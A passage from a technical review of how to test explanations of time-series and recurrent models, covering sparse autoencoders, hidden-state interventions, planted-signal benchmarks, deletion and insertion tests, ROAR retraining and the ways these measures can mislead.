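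*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* adapts this to models that read hospital records. Each of its 1,280 features has up to four time windows and a small set of variables, so a feature can represent, for example, blood pressure falling while a drug dose rises over several hours. A separate component, trained to fit the model's predictions, selects the features that matter for a particular patient.

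The study explained models that predict death, readmission or a long stay from 48 hours of intensive-care data. To measure faithfulness, it replaced the observations that each method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable and recorded how much the prediction changed. A higher score is better:

| Model explained | Type | Sparse autoencoder | Integrated gradients | Temporal saliency rescaling |
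|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Transformer | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| Discrete, pretrained | Transformer | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| HyMaTE | Mamba and transformer | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| BAT | Transformer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| STraTS | Transformer | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

The autoencoder did best on four models, but on STraTS integrated gradients scored about four times as high. The study attributes this to STraTS averaging its internal representations, which mixes information from different variables. The autoencoder needs each representation to stay tied to one variable. Of the five models, only HyMaTE, which combines Mamba with a transformer, has a recurrent part, and none is an LSTM or another classical RNN. There is reason to expect the autoencoder to work poorly on classical RNNs, because their hidden state mixes all the variables at every step, but the study doesn't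 test this.

The features were fairly stable. After the researchers retrained the whole method, matching features shared 77% of their variables. Setting features to zero in order of importance changed the predictions more than doing so in random order. The time windows, the most distinctive part of the design, hardly affected faithfulness and mainly made the features easier to read. Without the feature labels, which a language model wrote, verbal explanations based on the features were no longer clearly better than those based on scores for single observations.

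In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to encode the input series instead of the activations. The method therefore works on models that users can reach only through an online service, but it can't show what the hidden state contains. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding a series that gets the same prediction as the original. To test a feature, the method changes it, rebuilds the series, and runs the model again.

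TimeSAE had the best average rank for faithfulness among eleven methods, and integrated gradients had the worst. CounTS, another method based on altered series, did better than TimeSAE on two of the five datasets. The measure compares the model's output for the original series with its output for a series rebuilt without the important features, so an inaccurate reconstruction would also raise the score. Comparing two rebuilt series, one with the features and one without, would avoid this. The models being explained were transformers and a linear forecaster, so again there is no evidence for recurrent networks.

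### Changing the state to see whether the output follows

Decoding a quantity from the hidden state doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose an RNN receives only the pump's temperature, and the pressure always rises with it. A probe could still decode the pressure from the hidden state. A network may also store a value that doesn't affect its output or later states. Oublal and colleagues also distinguish what a model encodes from why it makes a prediction.

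Researchers can test whether a network uses the quantity a probe decodes by changing the hidden state. Suppose an RNN predicts pump alarms, and a probe reads a fault probability of 0.8 after the first alarm. A researcher can shift the state just enough for the probe to read 0.2 and then let the network continue. If the network uses this quantity as the exact filter does, its predicted probability of another alarm should fall from 0.644 to 0.356. If an alarm then arrives, the probe should read 0.584 instead of 0.919. If neither number changes much, the network probably doesn't rely on what the probe decoded.

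A large shift can produce a state that the network never reaches on its own, the hidden-state equivalent of an off-distribution input. To reduce this risk, the researcher can take the new value from a real run, such as the state after a silent first hour, for which the filter also gives 0.2. Copying that whole state would prove nothing, because an RNN's later outputs always depend on its state. The researcher should instead copy only the part that the probe reads, and compare the result with an equally large shift in a random direction. Even then, a lack of effect may only mean that the network also stores the information elsewhere.

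Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, traced a mechanism down to individual units and tested it by changing them. They trained RNNs to imitate sequences from an HMM, with random noise as input instead of observations. In the simplest case, the HMM had two states, each with its own typical symbol, and switched between them with probability 0.05 per step. The RNN had 150 hidden units.

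Without noise, the network's state always settled at the same fixed point. The network did not have a separate stable fixed point for each state of the HMM, as one might expect from the network that remembered three bits. With noise, its state moved around a closed loop with two slow regions, one for each typical symbol. Fixed-point analysis without input would have missed the switching.

Torre and colleagues found six units that start the switches, three for each direction, and called them kick neurons. While the state is in a slow region, two larger groups of units accumulate the noise. When enough has built up, it activates three of the kick neurons, and the state moves quickly and almost predictably to the other region.

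To test this account, they ran the network from the same starting states with the same noise, with and without changes to particular units. The state stayed in its slow region when they silenced the kick neurons, and also when they cut off the noise that reached these neurons through the larger groups. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the other region. The same manipulations on units outside the larger groups did not disrupt the switching, so the switching wasn't sensitive to just any disturbance.

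This explains much more than a list of scores or a successful probe does, but it concerns a small network that produces symbols from noise. An RNN that reads a sensor has to estimate a hidden state from observations, and may do so differently. When the HMM had up to five states in a chain, the RNN still reproduced its output accurately but formed no additional slow regions. It represented the intermediate states by changing how the output weights read the loop. A five-state HMM would therefore be a good surrogate for this network's behaviour, but a search for five separate states inside the network would fail.

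## Testing an explanation of a sequence model

For a model trained on real data, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with the one under test. Simulated data can provide one, at least in part, so it makes sense to start there:

1. Plant a known signal in simulated series and train the model on them.
2. Confirm that the model uses the signal.
3. Compare the explanation with the signal's position.
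4. Check that the explanation does better than random rankings.
5. Run deletion and insertion tests on real data. These change the input in order of the scores and measure how the output responds.

This procedure tests faithfulness. Whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output, as in the user study of ReX, is a separate question.

### Planting a signal and confirming its use

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents a software package for planting signals, an approach that the 2020 synthetic benchmark also used. The package builds each series as

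$$x=n+f$$

where $n$ is a background, such as noise or a seasonal pattern, and $f$ is the signal, which is zero outside a chosen window. The package records the window and measures how well an explanation matches it. One measure is the share of the total score that falls inside the window. If the window covers two of six pump readings and they receive 70% of the total score, the result is 0.7. Equal scores for all six readings would give 0.33.

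This comparison is fair only if the model relies on the planted signal. High accuracy is some evidence that it does, but Baer warns that the simulation may introduce other differences between the classes that the model can use instead. Standardising each series can create such a difference. A planted temperature rise increases the spread of the whole series, so dividing by the spread shrinks the readings outside the window too. The model could then identify the class without using the rise itself.

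The tester already has the background without the signal, so two direct checks are easy and need no replacement rule. If subtracting the signal $f$ barely changes the model's output, the model is using something else. When series are standardised, the subtraction should keep the original scaling, because rescaling would remove the shortcut along with the signal. Moving the signal to another time should leave the output unchanged, unless its timing is supposed to matter.

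Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, consider planting a signal in real data the most valid of the tests they reviewed. They caution that a model may behave very differently on inputs without the planted signal, so a good result may not hold for those inputs. The planted signal should therefore resemble what matters in the real task. If a pump model has to recognise a pressure drop followed by a temperature rise, planting a single spike is a poor test of whether the explanation can handle that pattern.

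### Random rankings and stronger baselines

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, compare explanations with two artificial ones. One assigns random scores. The other, called the oracle, marks the true location of the signal, so it requires data where that location is known, such as simulated data. A sound test should rank the oracle first and the random scores at or near the bottom.

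One test replaced high-scoring time steps and measured the loss in accuracy. Using the average for each time step as the replacement, it ranked the oracle sixth of ten explanations on a dataset that was hard to classify. The oracle came first when the test combined four replacement rules. Without an oracle, the first result would have looked like evidence for the five explanations ranked above it.

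Random scores can also do surprisingly well. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) reports a faithfulness score of 0.57 for random maps of a convolutional network and describes it as relatively high. Löffler and colleagues also replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to test whether the maps depend on the model. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP then gave clearly different maps, but layer-wise relevance propagation often gave similar ones. This suggests that its maps partly reflected the input or the network's structure rather than what the network had learned. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because random maps differ every time and so pass it too.

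For forecasts, a random ranking is a weak baseline. Recent readings usually matter most, so any method that favours them will beat a random ranking, even if it reveals nothing about the model. Ranking the readings from latest to earliest is a better baseline. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar control for images, an edge filter that highlights outlines without access to the model.

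### How deletion and insertion tests work

A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring entries first, so the output should change quickly if the scores are faithful. An insertion test starts from a fully replaced series and restores the highest-scoring entries first, so the output should quickly return to its original value. Restoring the top three of five entries gives the same series as deleting the bottom two, so an insertion test produces the same series, in reverse order, as a deletion test that starts with the lowest scores.

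The degradation score combines both directions:

$$D=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(p_i^{\text{low}}-p_i^{\text{high}}\bigr)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{low}}$ is the predicted probability after removing the $i$ lowest-scoring entries, and $p_i^{\text{high}}$ is the probability after removing the $i$ highest-scoring ones. The score can range from −1 to 1.

The pump HMM with five alarms shows what a correct ranking achieves. Its exact conditional Shapley values rank the latest alarm highest and the earliest lowest. The filter can skip the update for a removed alarm, so no replacement is necessary:

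| Alarms removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.964 | 0.869 | 0.790 | 0.715 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| Lowest score first | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.919 | 0.800 | 0.500 |

The degradation score is 0.127 on a scale that goes up to 1. No other ranking of these alarms can score higher, because the alarms largely repeat each other's information. Judging a score therefore requires comparing it with the scores of other rankings of the same series.

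Most recurrent networks can't skip an observation, so a deletion test has to replace it. The output may then change because the altered series is unrealistic rather than because the original observation was important. The explanations that the test is meant to check have the same problem.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar images, not from lost information.

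The test can also favour an explanation that uses the same replacement rule as the test. Occlusion that replaces each reading with 40 °C gives its highest score to the reading whose replacement changes the output most, so no method can beat it on the first step of a deletion test that also uses 40 °C, whether or not that replacement makes sense.

### What retraining after removal cures

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-scoring inputs in every training and test example with a fixed value, trains a new model from scratch, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on examples that contain the replacement value, that value is no longer outside the training distribution.

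"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" checked ROAR (remove and retrain) on simulated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless inputs were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

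But ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), ROAR shows which variables matter for accuracy in general, not which ones matter for a specific prediction. If a pump model doesn't use the pressure sensor, a model retrained without the temperature readings may still use it.

Redundant inputs cause a related problem. If either of two words reveals a review's sentiment, removing the one that the first model used still lets the retrained model use the other. Madsen and colleagues therefore remove a tenth of the words at a time, retrain, and compute new scores before removing more. They tested this on LSTMs with attention and on a transformer. On a set of medical records with many redundancies, gradients did better than random only when the scores were recomputed. No method was best across all eight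 datasets, and integrated gradients rarely did enough better than plain gradients to justify taking about 50 times as much computation. Recomputing moves the test even further from the original explanation, because most of the scores come from new models and the result therefore describes the method rather than a particular set of scores.

Retraining can also introduce a new error. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose faults appear late in a pump's record and harmless disturbances appear early. If the explanation is good, the test removes late readings from one class and early readings from the other, and the retrained model can learn the class from where readings were removed. Accuracy then stays high, and the test wrongly rates the explanation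 as poor.

Rong and colleagues trained an image classifier only on the shapes of the removed regions. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. This casts doubt on an earlier result from Hooker and colleagues, who filled the removed regions with a fixed colour and found that several basic methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random.

Rong and colleagues hide the shape of the removed region by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They ranked eight explanation methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. The two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01) when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, but had a correlation of 0.61 with the new fill. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so Rong and colleagues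 dropped the retraining and saved 99% of the computation.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) argues that this way of filling gaps depends on the properties of images. It might suit short gaps in a slowly changing temperature record, but it doesn't suit a log of user actions, because the average of a login and a payment is meaningless.

### When deletion and ground truth disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues found in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (June 2025) that the results of deletion tests often don't agree with the known location of a planted signal. They should agree if deletion tests measure whether an explanation finds the right entries.

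Baer and colleagues simulated eight datasets with two classes and 150 time steps per series. Each series contained noise and one pattern at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes in a dataset had the same type of pattern. In four datasets the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained them with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. All but one of the trained networks were at least 90% accurate.

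For the ground-truth measure, they calculated how well high scores coincided with the pattern, rescaled so that a random ranking scores zero. For the deletion measure, they used the degradation score and replaced entries with either zero or random noise. On average, explanations matched the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but scored better on the deletion measure for class 0 in six. Across datasets and classes, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

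For one ResNet that distinguished weak from strong sine waves, occlusion had a ground-truth score of 0.308 for the weak class and 0.681 for the strong class. Its degradation scores, with zero as the replacement value, were 0.561 and 0.231. If the ground truth is right, a researcher who had only the degradation scores would have trusted the weak-class explanations more, although the strong-class explanations were better.

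The study shows that a difference in strength or length is enough to cause these effects, but it doesn't establish why the measures disagree. Baer and colleagues suggest that a network may use only part of a pattern, such as the edges of a level shift, while the ground truth includes the whole pattern. The values that replace deleted readings could also favour one class, because a two-class model has to assign even a blank series to one of them. If it chooses class 1, deleting readings from a class 1 series may barely lower the probability of class 1, however good the ranking is.

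The ground truth may be incomplete because of the standardisation. If Baer and colleagues standardised each series separately, as their description suggests, the background noise in the sine-wave example would have a standard deviation of about 0.91 in the weak class and 0.75 in the strong class. This difference is enough to identify the class from the 90 background readings alone about 90% of the time. A network could therefore use these readings, even though they are labelled irrelevant in the ground truth.

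Running the model on a series with every value replaced would show whether its output favors one class. Reporting results separately for each class is also useful, because an average can hide the fact that a test works for only one class.

### The same method on four datasets

Results can vary just as much between datasets. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, August 2026) compared explanations of MOMENT, a pretrained transformer for forecasting. Each explanation ranked the latest 128 time steps, or lags, by their importance to the forecast for each of the next 72 steps.

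The test replaced the highest-ranked lags with the dataset's mean. A forecast step passed if it changed by at least a minimum percentage and changed more, by a set margin, than when the test replaced random or low-ranked lags. The table shows the percentage of forecast steps that passed:

| Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain, without surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial monitoring | 13.9 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
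| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Illness | 17.0 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

TimeSHAP's pass rate ranged from 99.1% down to 44.4% on the illness data, even though it also replaces removed values with averages, which should help it in this test. The replacement value alone can't explain the low result, because integrated gradients reached 76.1% on the same data with the same replacement. On the weather data, TimeSHAP did better than integrated gradients. So a method's good result on one dataset is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

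The pass rates also depend on how Li and colleagues defined a pass, but they don't report the minimum change or the margin they used. Because the minimum is a percentage of the forecast, a forecast close to zero can pass after a very small change.

NVExplain's scores measure how far the model's internal representation moves as the input window advances, giving more weight to recent movements. They don't measure the effect on the forecast. On the weather data, the scores were highest for recent lags and decreased smoothly for older ones. Ranking the lags from latest to earliest might have done about as well, but the comparison didn't include that baseline.

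### From an average to a single prediction

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, September 2026) tested explanations of a convolutional network that forecasts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. The test used a random sample of 30 of the 174,685 series in the data, each for one product in one store.

Deleting days in order of their scores changed the forecast faster than deleting them in random order. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion. Chance alone would rarely produce average gaps this large, and the results were similar when Kechyn repeated the calculation with five random seeds. The sample of 30 is small but large enough to show that the scores beat random ones on average.

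The gaps varied widely between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the scores would do worse than random for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Testing more series would make the averages more precise but wouldn't reduce this spread. Kechyn also warns against concluding that the method explains every series equally well.

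The same caution applies to the small error margins in other studies. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* reports average faithfulness scores for the sparse autoencoder on hospital data, with standard deviations of 0.004 or less. These standard deviations describe the uncertainty of the averages, not the variation between patients.

A manager who wants to know why one product's forecast is high should therefore test the explanation on that forecast. One way is to compare the explanation's ranking of the days with 99 random rankings. If replacing days in the explanation's order changes the forecast faster than at least 95 of the random orders do, luck is an unlikely reason. But random rankings scatter the replaced days, while real scores often cluster, so the altered series may be very different. Shifting the actual scores along the series by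 random amounts keeps the clusters and makes the comparison fairer.

The test also has to use the scores the user will see. Kechyn's main method reveals groups of inputs, such as recent trend and promotions, one at a time and records each change in the forecast as that group's contribution. The contributions add up to the forecast whatever order the groups are revealed in, so their sum isn't evidence that they are faithful. The deletion test used a ranking of individual positions, apparently from a gradient-based version of SHAP that Kechyn otherwise uses for charts. If so, the results support the SHAP scores, not the group contributions.

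### Comparing overlapping windows

Many models process a long record in overlapping windows, so the same reading appears in several explanations. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether these explanations agree. They placed each series at the start, middle or end of a longer window, added three extra variables, and filled everything outside the original series with noise. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the order of the scores for the original readings. Tau is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

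For integrated gradients on heart recordings, tau was 0.954 with an LSTM, 0.129 with a temporal convolutional network and 0.315 with a transformer. The LSTM's tau was high mainly because its explanations gave high scores to the last time steps wherever the series was. On a power-demand dataset, feature permutation had a tau of 0.936 for the LSTM, but at most 4% of the original readings were among its top scores. Agreement between windows is therefore useful only for explanations that have already passed a test with a known signal.

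Löffler and colleagues also had trouble explaining recurrent networks. They tested explanation methods on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a series in both directions, using sensor data from an electric screwdriver. The network was 85% accurate, but no method reliably gave high scores to the labelled stretches of the recording.

The size of a score can correctly change between windows. In the pump HMM, the latest alarm counts most, and the same alarm counts less in a window that ends an hour later. Balestra and colleagues therefore compare the order of scores. Even the order can correctly change if a new reading changes what earlier ones mean, as when a reset signal erases one alarm but not another. Disagreement between windows doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason to test the readings involved.

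Balestra and colleagues also swapped the informative variable with a noise variable to see whether the high scores moved with it. For the convolutional network and the transformer, the scores often didn't. However, the team trained separate models on the original and swapped data, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the explanations.

### Changing the replacement rule

Repeating a deletion test with a different replacement rule shows whether the result depends on the rule. *GRAIL* (2026) tests explanations of time series with two rules, one that produces unrealistic series and one that generates realistic values. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also uses two rules, but for images.

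The amount of input that a test replaces at once also affects the result. Löffler and colleagues replaced either individual high-scoring points or a continuous stretch around the highest-scoring one. The two methods that did best with individual points did comparatively poorly with stretches. Replacing stretches suits a pump fault that lasts for hours, but it may give a correct explanation a low score if the important readings are far apart.

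A second check is to recompute the explanation with another rule. The HMM's two alarms rank in the same order under the interventional and conditional rules. But two rules can give the same ranking and still lead to different conclusions. In the series of two readings where the model returns the second, that reading ranks first under both rules, but only the interventional scores show that the model ignores the first reading.

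### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores piled on the last steps | The network has forgotten earlier readings, or the gradient has faded | Replace all the early readings together and see whether the output changes |
| Every variable lit at one time | The method finds the time but not the variable | Plant a signal in one variable only |
| Scores near zero for a confident prediction | A saturated output, or readings that repeat each other | Replace the whole run of readings |
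| A high score for a reading that the model doesn't use | Conditional replacement, which credits related readings | Compute the interventional score |
| Good deletion results for one class only | The model assigns blank series to the other class | Run the model on a fully replaced series |
| Same map after randomising the weights | The map reflects the input or the network's structure | Use another method |
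| Different rankings in overlapping windows | An unstable method, or a later reading that changes what earlier ones mean | Change the disputed readings in both windows |
| Different rankings under two replacement rules | Unrealistic series, or rules that answer different questions | Inspect the altered series and choose the rule that fits the question |
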